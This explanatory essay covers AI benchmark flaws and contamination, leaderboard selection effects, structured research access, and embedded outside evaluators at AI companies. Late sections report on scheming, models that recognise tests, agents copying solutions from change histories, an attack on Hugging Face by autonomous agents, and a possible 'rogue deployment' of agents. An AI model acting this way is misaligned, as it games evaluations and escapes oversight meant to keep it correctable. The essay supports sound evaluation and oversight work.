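SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of how well models write software. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the issue's description and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. It passes if its code satisfies tests that it can't see, though anyone can download them. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the test and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

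The company had audited 138 problems that its model o3 didn't reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required details missing from the description. For example, one imported a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for extra features that the model had no reason to add.

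Those 82 problems are 16.4% of the benchmark. If all of them were impossible, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. The ceiling is uncertain, because some of the faulty problems were very difficult rather than impossible, and the audit did not check the other 362.

To look for contamination, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on every problem. GPT-5 was given the official fix and had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal it. A second model graded how much the tested model revealed, and in the strongest cases another checked that GPT-5 hadn't leaked the answer. All three tested models reproduced details of some fixes or descriptions. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recalled a fix when given only the problem's ID.

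This contamination helped the models more because the tests were faulty. If a test requires a name that the task description doesn't mention, a model unfairly has to guess it, unless it has memorized the name and can pass easily. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a new setting that the description didn't specify, and in its reasoning the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced that setting.

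OpenAI published examples but no count of the problems each model had memorized, so the size of the effect on scores is unknown. It is also unclear how much harm came from publishing the benchmark, because the original fixes were already public. A model could have learned them from the projects even if the list of 500 problems had been kept secret.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which no model had recited a complete fix. Later in 2026 it withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's tasks are broken. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

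That score is suspiciously high. OpenAI's automated review, with a researcher making the final decision, marked 200 tasks as broken. In about 30 of them the main fault was that the tests were too lenient, but the other 170 were unfair to the model. A model that failed all 170 could score at most 76.7%, so the best model must have passed at least 26 of them. It may have guessed well, remembered the fixes or copied them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

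### The trust that a private test needs

A private test makes this kind of memorising harder, but outsiders then have to take its owner's word that the questions are sound. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The corrected version, released in June, fixed 135 problems and dropped 12, together 42% of the test. Mathematicians outside the project couldn't have found most of these errors, because they had never seen the problems.

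Publishing a test doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it quickly either. FrontierMath's errors came to light about 18 months after it was announced. Anyone could examine SWE-bench Verified, yet OpenAI published its audit of that test 18 months after its release. OpenAI notes that AI models now make such faults much easier to find. Owners can use these models to audit a private test without showing it to anyone else, so they have less excuse for leaving errors in place.

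Users of a private test must also trust that no developer has seen the questions. This is difficult with a closed model, because the evaluator has to send every question to the company's servers. Some companies offer a service that keeps no logs, but the evaluator can't verify this. An open-weight model avoids the problem if the evaluator runs it on a private machine.

The answer to a secret test question can already be public. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one FrontierMath problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author hadn't known the paper existed, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

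### Who owned FrontierMath, and who had seen it

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, announced FrontierMath in November 2024. Many people, including some of the mathematicians who wrote its problems, assumed that no AI company had access to the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored just over 25% (Fortune, 2025). On the same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support.

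A LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that contributors had not known about the funding. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised there and confirmed that OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions. Besiroglu said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing this earlier, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms of its arrangement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems. Epoch was also preparing 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Romer objected that OpenAI would still own the wording of those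 50 problems. He wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen.

A company can also keep a promise not to train on a test and still use the test to shape its models, as several commenters on the LessWrong post pointed out. If it holds the questions, it can score every experimental model on them and keep whichever training method does best, which rivals without the questions can't do.

The held-out problems allow a partial check. In early 2026 OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in the three easier tiers. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those and 42% of the other 53, a difference that was not statistically significant. But with so few held-out problems, the 95% range for the difference runs from about −5 to +25 points, which is compatible with either no advantage or a large one.

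The pattern was reversed on the hardest tier, where GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the problems that OpenAI had and 50% of those it didn't. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* calls this no evidence of over-fitting. That is fair, but the hidden problems may have been easier, which would make them a poor control. Both sets of scores also predate the correction of the faulty problems. There is no good evidence that OpenAI cheated. The damage came from letting people believe that the test, which made OpenAI's model famous, was independent of the company.

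### The best of ten equal models

Even with sound questions that no model has seen, a company can get a flattering score by testing many versions of a model and publishing the best. Chatbot Arena is a website that scores models by having people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that companies could test unreleased versions there in private without having to publish their scores. They counted 27 of these versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4.

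Suppose a company enters ten variants, all equally good, with a true score of 1,200. Luck in the votes gives each measured score a standard deviation of 10 points. Any one variant has a 93.3% chance of scoring below 1,215, so the chance that all ten do is 0.933^10, or about 50%. The average for the best of ten is:

1,200 + 10 × 1.54 ≈ 1,215

Here 1.54 is the average maximum of ten independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The company has gained about 15 points without improving anything. It would gain about 6 points with two variants and about 20 with 27 variants.

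Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by entering two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which operates the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but the trick needs only ordinary noise to work.

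LMArena's better argument is that the gain is small. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks to zero as new people vote on the released model. The 11-point figure fits the calculation above if the standard deviation is about 5 points instead of 10. LMArena also criticised a simulation in which Singh and colleagues found much larger gains, because the result depended on how much they assumed the variants would differ. Singh and colleagues' paper also reports that result inconsistently, giving about 100 points for ten variants in one place and 50 points for 20 in another.

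*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note supporting Arena in the dispute, adds that the simulation mixes luck with real differences in quality, and that helping companies find their best variant is part of a benchmark's job. The second point is reasonable if the variant is better in general. But it may only be better at pleasing Arena's voters, and fresh votes from the same kind of people won't reveal that.

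Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Many of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and LMArena was defending its own product. Arena now labels such scores "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public version, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026. Companies may still test several variants and receive the results privately, and the rules don't require anyone to publish the number of variants tested.

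On a fixed set of questions the gain is usually smaller, because similar variants get lucky on the same questions. If their scores correlate at ρ, the 15.4-point gain shrinks to 15.4 × √(1 − ρ). In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) measured a correlation of 0.46 in one family of models when they treated individual questions as the random sample, and 0.92 when they treated whole subjects as the random sample for one of the two benchmarks. The gain would be about 11 points in the first case and 4 in the second.

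Even without this trick, many models score too close together to show which is better. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on another leaderboard and found that the higher-ranked model's lead was not statistically significant in 391 of them.

### Partial openness

Test makers can publish part of an evaluation, or publish it later, and each arrangement protects something different.

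| Arrangement | What it protects | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the questions once the test retires | The answers, while the test is in use | Errors come to light after people have relied on the scores |
| Publish a sample and hide the rest | Most of the answers, and some outside checking | The sample may be better than the remainder |
| Publish transcripts without the questions | Knowledge of how the model got its score | Outsiders can't judge whether a question was fair |
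| Register every run before scoring it | An honest count of attempts | Questions may be faulty or already known to the developer |

Delayed publication suits a test that will be useful only briefly. If the delay is long, evaluators should keep the models' answers so they can rescore them if someone finds an error after the models have been retired.

A small public sample can reveal widespread errors in a benchmark. Epoch has published 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems, with logs of models' attempts. If 42% of the original problems were faulty, a random sample of 12 would have contained about five faulty ones, and the chance of drawing none would have been about 0.1%. Experts who checked such a sample carefully could have reported the errors early. But the owner would have to draw the sample at random, since a sample of the best problems would hide the errors.

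Transcripts are most useful for catching shortcuts, such as copying a fix from a project's history. Removing every trace of the question from them takes a lot of work, and they are incomplete when companies encrypt their models' reasoning.

Registration deals directly with the best-of-ten problem. Before a run, the company would record the exact version and settings, and the leaderboard would then publish every score. Singh and colleagues want Arena to ban withdrawing scores and set a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, asks for a note beside the top model giving the number of variants tested and all their scores. Yang and Chen would also have leaderboards record how a company chose its candidates before it saw any results, and warn that declaring a number doesn't prove it is accurate.

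Registration works best when the test questions are hidden, because a company that has the questions can try a hundred variants in private and register only the one that scores highest.

Some tests can avoid the conflict by using questions that nobody has answered. Epoch AI now gives models 68 mathematics problems that were unsolved in August 2026, with up to $300 and 72 hours for each attempt. By the end of October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of them, all after the tested models' training data ended. Epoch can publish the problems because there were no answers to leak, and a computer can check proofs written in the language Lean. Few subjects offer questions like that, and a test this hard can't distinguish between models that solve none of the problems.

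## Research interfaces to models that stay closed

Evaluators can test the strongest commercial models only through the interfaces their developers provide. Ordinary APIs give them model versions that can change, hidden components and incomplete information. Developers could fix much of this without publishing any weights.

### Lending the tool but keeping the file

This approach is usually called structured access. Shevlane (2022) proposed it in *Structured Access* as a general way to deploy AI. A model's weights are information that people can inspect, copy and pass on, but they also work as a tool when run on a computer. A developer can let people use the tool in some ways without giving them the weights.

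The developer needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what, through software such as filters or procedures such as vetting customers. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from getting around the use controls by retraining or copying the model.

Shevlane argues that publishing a model with some pieces missing is a poor substitute for keeping it on the developer's own servers. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would say offensive things, so they released it without the final code needed to produce text. People could either get no text or find replacement code online and get everything. Hosting the model gives the developer finer control, including the option to withdraw an ability that later turns out to be harmful.

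Shevlane was mainly concerned with misuse, but also suggested that developers let academics run interpretability tests on private models without giving them copies. Critics object that structured access gives companies too much power. Shevlane replies that other bodies could make the access decisions, or governments could regulate them. So far, companies have mostly made these decisions themselves.

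### What researchers asked for

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) examined 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers to find out what a research interface should provide. Five of the 15 papers on evaluation relied only on an API. None of the 19 papers on alignment or the 25 on interpretability did, because that work usually involves retraining a model or looking inside it.

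The sample leans towards industry because it consists of papers from five AI companies and laboratories and papers that cite them. Published papers also can't show what research was never done, so the interviews are more useful for that. Seven researchers, all based mainly in academia, said that access often determined which projects they pursued.

Eight complained about missing information. In one case, an author published an explanation of a model's behaviour that assumed its developer had trained it on human feedback. Several credible sources later told the author that this assumption was wrong, which left the explanation without a basis.

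Bucknall and Trager recommend a "research API" that gives trusted researchers access to information about the model, output probabilities, stable versions, fine-tuning and families of related models. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) also recommends stable versions and a structured access programme, and adds fast appeals for researchers. Some APIs have since become less flexible. Anthropic, for example, removed the temperature setting from its API.

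### Six features and what they cost

**Snapshots that stay available for a long time** let other people repeat a test, but the developer has to keep hardware ready for models that few customers use. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer dated snapshots, but promise only months of notice before retiring them. It would be cheaper to load each retired model for one announced week per quarter, which would take about a thirteenth of the machine time needed to run it continuously.

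**Log-probabilities** make the grammar tests described earlier possible. They take almost no extra computation, because the model produces them anyway, but they also help people who want to copy the model. A full list for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes about 200 kilobytes for every token of text, whereas a linguist needs one sum per sentence. A developer could return only such sums, rounded to one decimal place, and limit how many each researcher gets, since otherwise someone could score every possible next word in turn and rebuild the full list. Some hosts of open-weight models return probabilities, while OpenAI has withdrawn part of this access.

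**Access to a model without hidden instructions or filters** lets testers attribute its answers to the model itself. The main drawback is the safety risk, because filters block dangerous requests. British and American government institutes tested American models with system-level safeguards off when comparing them with Kimi K3, so companies can evidently provide such access. For other researchers, a developer could leave the filters on, publish the hidden instructions and flag every answer that a filter changed or blocked.

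**Fine-tuning** a model shows whether its earlier training only suppressed an ability rather than removed it. The developer has to pay for the fine-tuning and store each altered copy. OpenAI has sold a limited fine-tuning service. At a minimum, Bucknall and Trager want researchers to be able to train a model on example answers and to know exactly how the procedure works. Without those details, researchers can't compare the effects of fine-tuning on two different models.

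**A version without refusal training** lets evaluators distinguish what a model can't do from what it refuses to do. They don't have to remove the refusals themselves or wonder whether they did it badly. OpenAI made such a version of gpt-oss for its own worst-case tests. Anonymous customers should not get one for a model with dangerous abilities.

**Free credits** pay for the thousands of answers that a precise estimate requires. A doctoral student told Bucknall and Trager that experiments get expensive when the results have to be statistically significant. OpenAI was already subsidising researchers' access in 2023, though Bucknall and Trager thought this might not lower the cost enough. Credits are cheap for a developer, but they let it choose who studies its models. Bucknall and Trager suggest that a board independent of the company's own research could decide who gets access. The same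 board could also award credits.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, presents an "Access–Risk Matrix" that matches kinds of access with security risks, including theft of intellectual property and weaponisation by adversaries. The ratings below are rough judgements about the six features and assume that the model stays on the developer's servers.

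| Feature | Added risk of misuse | Added risk of copying | Safeguard that still allows the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived snapshots | Low, though old versions may have weaker safeguards | Low | Limit retired versions to registered researchers |
| Log-probabilities | Low | High for full lists, much lower for one rounded sum per sentence | Rounding and a quota |
| No hidden instructions or filters | Low without the instructions, high without the filters | Low | Publish the instructions and flag filtered answers |
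| Fine-tuning | High, because it can undo refusals | Low, since the weights stay put | Screen the training examples and delete the altered copy afterwards |
| No refusal training | Very high for a dangerous model | Moderate, because it answers questions the public version refuses | Vetted users, full logs and a short period of access |
| Free credits | Low | High if distillers pose as researchers | Identity checks and a spending limit |

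Most of these features don't need strict vetting. Unfiltered models, fine-tuning and versions without refusals do, and for these it makes sense to follow Bucknall and Trager's principle of giving a project only the access it requires. They admit that tiers of access raise hard questions about who counts as a researcher and who decides.

### Sending the experiment to the model

Some evaluations need a model's internal activations, which none of the six features provides. A researcher could instead send an experiment to the server that holds the weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric, the publicly funded American service, does this for open-weight models. It works roughly like this:

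1. The researcher writes a program that specifies which activations to read or change.
2. The server runs the program while the model processes the researcher's prompts.
3. The server returns the results, and the weights stay where they are.

A closed model would also need a check on what leaves the server. Suppose a model has 80 layers, each of which produces 10,000 numbers, called activations, per token. A 1,000-token prompt would then produce 800 million activations, or 1.6 gigabytes at two bytes each, which would be very useful to someone trying to copy the model. Bucknall and Trager point out that a researcher can train a probe on activations without seeing them. The server could then return only the probe's accuracy, which is a single number.

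Their interviewees disagreed about how much a company could hide this way. One thought researchers could map where things happen in a model without seeing the exact numbers. Another thought any such service would reveal a lot about the model's design, including the number and sizes of its parts.

A simple probe adds little computing, since it needs about 10,000 multiplications per token and the model itself needs billions. Security checks could slow the research service more than the probe does, so Bucknall and Trager suggest that a developer might run the service separately from the commercial API. The researcher has to trust the developer to run the experiment on the right model and return the true result.

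### Letting neither side see the other's secrets

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. It could let evaluators run a private test without showing the company their questions. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, some current processors and AI chips support remote attestation, which means that they can prove what software they are running. An evaluation could use this as follows:

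1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that runs the test and outputs only the score.
2. The chip loads the program into the enclave and signs a fingerprint of it.
3. Both sides check that the fingerprint matches the program they agreed on.
4. The developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends the questions, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
5. The program runs the test, and both sides receive the score.

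Anthropic has worked on the underlying technology for its ordinary service. Its *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a way to process encrypted data that only servers verified as trustworthy can read. The non-profit OpenMined has proposed that evaluators develop their test program on mock versions of the model and data, then have it run remotely on the real ones. This would let them fix bugs without seeing anything secret.

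The overhead is modest. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, cites measurements on an H100 in which protection reduced tokens processed per second by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one. But both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer, including its secret keys and its defences against physical snooping. Song adds that the method works only on particular chips, which don't include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

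An enclave also doesn't guarantee that the developer supplied the same weights its customers use. The agreed program could output a fingerprint of the weights along with the score, so that evaluators could confirm that two tests used the same model. To check whether the public service also uses that model, they would need evidence of which weights answer ordinary requests.

### Proving which model answered

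In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype built with outside cryptographers that provides evidence of this kind. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model. Evaluators also worry about the opposite, since a company could answer test questions with a more expensive model to raise its scores, as Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*.

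FlashProve has four steps:

1. The developer publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fits one exact set of weights without revealing them.
2. A user sends a request and gets a reply.
3. The developer computes a proof that the committed weights produced that reply.
4. The user checks the proof on an ordinary processor, without needing the weights.

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives figures for Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. The commitment takes about 39 minutes and lasts for about 16 million requests. One H100 can then prove about 110 tokens per second. Proving takes about 72 times as much processor time as running the model normally, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes, and checking it takes about 17 seconds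 on 24 processor threads.

Nobody would pay 72 times the price for every reply, but an evaluator doesn't need every reply proved. Suppose a company answers 5% of a test with a different model. If the evaluator picks 100 replies at random afterwards and asks for proofs, the chance that at least one of them came from the other model is:

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

Those 100 proofs, at 1,024 tokens each, would take about 16 minutes on one H100, and the evaluator would need about 28 minutes to check them. The company would have to fix its commitment before the test, and it must not learn which replies it has to prove until it has given them.

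This spot check would have several practical limits. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that 1,024 tokens is also the maximum length of a request, which is too short for most work with agents. Song points out that FlashProve proves a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, while commercial services use faster, slightly different arithmetic. These differences can change a word in a long reply, so an honest company might be unable to prove what its normal service had answered. It could serve evaluators the provable version from the start, but then the proofs wouldn't cover the version that everyone else uses.

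FlashProve doesn't cover hidden instructions or hidden reasoning either, so a proof can't solve the credit assignment problem. Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the working code all match. Сизов reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy the system.

Song's FlashProve-Next tries to cover hidden instructions and ordinary commercial arithmetic by checking random pieces of the computation instead of all of it. Under its default settings, a company could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the words, in every reply and still pass. Lowering that tolerance to 10% takes 6.6 times as many checks. Even with a lighter set of checks than the default, proving a reply from a model of only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a graphics processor. The first version also leaves out log-probabilities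 and user-chosen sampling settings, both of which evaluators often need.

### Testing for a silent swap

Evaluators can also look for a swap without the developer's help, using a method called model equality testing. They ask a set of questions many times at the start of a study, keep the answers, and repeat the questions later. A statistical test then estimates how likely the observed difference would be if nothing had changed.

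Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question 55% of the time, and a cheaper substitute does so 35% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the tester needs about this many answers from each date:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of "yes" on the two dates, and 7.84 comes from the chosen error rates. If the company has replaced the model completely, p₂ is 35% and the tester needs about 93 answers from each date. If it sends only a fifth of requests to the substitute, the share of "yes" falls from 55% to 51%, and the tester needs about 2,440 answers from each date.

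According to Song, earlier research found that model equality testing fails when a provider uses a substitute model for 20% of the answers or fewer. A company that uses a cheaper model only at busy times could therefore escape notice, especially if the tester asks all the questions at night.

A significant result doesn't show what changed. With a closed model, the first set of answers also comes from the company's own service, so the test can detect a change since those answers were collected, but it can't show whether the company was already serving something other than the model it advertised.

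Testing is much easier for someone who has the weights. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that records a compact fingerprint of a model's activations as it writes a reply. A checker with the same weights processes the text once and compares the result with the fingerprint, which takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The method suits a team that rents an open-weight model and suspects the host of serving a degraded version, but it doesn't help outside testers of a closed model.

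### Two years of political questions

Suppose a university group wants to know whether a company's models are becoming more left-wing or right-wing. Every three months for two years, it asks the company's newest model the same 50 questions through the API, for nine rounds in total. It asks each question 400 times, enough to estimate the share of each answer to within about five percentage points.

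A round produces 20,000 answers. At 100 tokens per question and 300 per answer, it uses two million input tokens and six million output tokens. At the prices hosts charged for Llama 3.1 405B, a round costs $106 and all nine cost about $950, so the group doesn't need free credits. It doesn't need log-probabilities either, because repeated sampling gives it the shares it wants. Since the group wants to know how the models behave as released, it doesn't need fine-tuning or a version without refusals, and it should record refusals as results.

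It does need two of the six features. One is access to every snapshot it tests until others have had time to repeat the work. If publication takes six months after the last round and critics get another six, the first snapshot has to stay available for three years, more than twice as long as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. One week of access per quarter would be enough, because a full round takes only 20,000 requests.

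A research interface should also offer a model without hidden instructions, or with instructions that the company publishes. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the effect of an instruction to stay neutral on elections for a change in the model's own leanings. The filters can stay on if the company flags the answers they affect. The default sampling settings also have to stay the same for each snapshot, particularly if customers can't set them.

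The group should also ask the first snapshot ten of the questions again in every round, at a cost of about $21. A clear shift in the answers would mean something had changed even though the model's name had not. With 400 answers per question on each date, the group would usually notice a shift of ten points on a single question, but it would probably miss an occasional swap to another model. It could catch such swaps with cryptographic proofs if a company offered them.

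The company also has to let the group publish its questions and all the answers. The group should publish them only after the last round, since publishing earlier would make it easier for the questions to get into the training data of later models.

If the company won't keep its snapshots available, the group can still report each model's answers on the test dates, but should limit its claims to those dates. Running the same questionnaire on a fixed open-weight model in every round would at least show whether the method gives stable results when the model doesn't change.

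## Outside evaluators working inside the company

Even a perfect research interface would show outsiders only the model. They couldn't see how the company trained it, what earlier versions did on the company's own computers, or whether anyone acted on a warning. Some companies have begun to address this by bringing in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access to its internal systems. Anthropic announced its first team in October 2026, and OpenAI followed in November.

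### Why a test before release comes late

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a model's final checkpoint shortly before release, often in a hurry. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that two evaluators, Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

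Apollo Research looks for scheming, which means that a model covertly works against its developer in pursuit of goals nobody intended. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), dated 29 September, lists three limitations of testing only the final checkpoint:

- A model can do serious harm inside the company long before release. It might start running without permission, or try to tamper with the model that will succeed it.
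- The risk depends on the company's procedures as well as on the model. Evaluators need to know whether the company's monitors cover every use and how staff respond to an alarm.
- Models increasingly recognise tests, so good behaviour in a test is weak evidence.

Apollo's main example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The problem arose well before the final checkpoint, so testing that checkpoint could not have caught it.

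The argument about timing is sound, but embedded evaluators still might not have prevented the attack. They would have had to examine the right model at the right moment, and OpenAI would have had to listen. Apollo Research also had an interest in the conclusion, since it was already preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published a day later, warned that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in the company's decisions.

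The non-profit evaluator METR had already tried something between testing released models and embedding evaluators in a company. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. Nobody could have reached that conclusion by testing released models. But this was a single study of four companies, whereas embedded evaluators are supposed to follow a company's work as it happens.

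### How much access, and who must give it

Charnock and colleagues separate three things that people tend to lump together as "access": what evaluators can do with the model, what they learn about it, and how much time they have. The time can range from none before release to more than 20 working days. They combine the other two into three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be suitable |
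|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the evaluation |

Charnock and colleagues designed these levels to clarify the word "appropriate" in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the Code must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, which can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. The researchers match best practice to AL1, the state of the art to AL2, and more innovative approaches to AL3. At AL1, the lowest level, evaluators can only send prompts and know very little about the model. This is the researchers' interpretation, and they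 expect the standards to change. If it is right, a company could comply with the Code for a minor update without giving evaluators any of the deep access described in earlier sections.

California and New York have passed laws covering large AI developers, but neither law, as signed, gives outside evaluators a right to enter a company or examine a model. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to report how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model. A company can comply by reporting that none were involved. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports.

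In 2026 several companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), they pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This pledge leaves each company to decide how much its partners may see, so in practice embedded evaluators in the United States depend on whatever contract they can negotiate.

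Companies have some good reasons to negotiate hard. Evaluators who can fine-tune a model and study its safety filters learn how to get around the filters. Charnock and colleagues also worry that evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. This risk is real, since METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Other industries handle it with separate teams, document rooms on the company's premises, and accounts that expire automatically. Those precautions take staff time, which is the other main burden, although a standard contract and a single contact person would reduce it.

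### From a veto to redactions at Anthropic

METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports before it had any staff inside the company. One of those reviews was Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could redact any part of their review or block it altogether. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers' conclusions didn't change while it reviewed the draft.

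Anthropic announced the new terms on 15 October 2026. Six METR employees received what the company calls employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that it can no longer veto publication. This matters even though Anthropic hadn't used its veto on the earlier review, because an evaluator who knows that the company can suppress a report may soften it in advance, and readers couldn't tell.

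The terms apply to METR in particular. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

### Four narrower agreements at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access on 12 September 2026. Ten days later, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that the company had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for OpenAI to fix problems before anyone publishes them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, then named four organisations. Their assignments differ a good deal:

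- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice.
- **METR** is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and chooses its own priorities within that run. The two have provisionally agreed on another assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
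- **Transluce**, a non-profit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.
- **Goodfire**, an interpretability company, is helping to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He welcomes the help, but a team that writes mainly for the company's own engineers doesn't provide the public with the same service as the other three.

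| | METR at Anthropic | The assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Employee-like access for assessing risk | A particular question, set of tests or training run for each |
| Staff and internal systems | Company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Apollo talks to pre-approved staff; no assessor can read the company's internal messages on Slack |
| Payment | METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers its computing costs |
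| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential information |
| Publication | No veto | Assessors write their own reports, but OpenAI can request delays, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells someone from Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks. Under the rule about conversations, Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word alone. It has to get a formal statement from OpenAI or establish the fact independently, for instance from the monitoring records. If OpenAI declines to make a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

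This rule is defensible because a remark over lunch may be wrong, and a company should be able to correct it. But asking OpenAI for a statement also alerts it to what employees are telling the evaluators. If the list of approved contacts is short, the company may easily guess who spoke.

The restriction on internal-only models is harder to reconcile with the purpose of embedding. Transluce will examine at least one such model, along with its unedited reasoning text, but *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's public report can cover only released models. The dangers that Apollo described arise before release, so the public won't hear about the part of the work that best justifies embedding. OpenAI's independent safety committee will get the full report, which is a real safeguard if the committee is willing to confront management, but outsiders won't be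 able to judge whether it does.

### What the evaluators themselves asked for

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, was an attempt to set the terms before the companies did. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and staff from METR, Transluce and SecureBio, all in a personal capacity. They set five minimum conditions:

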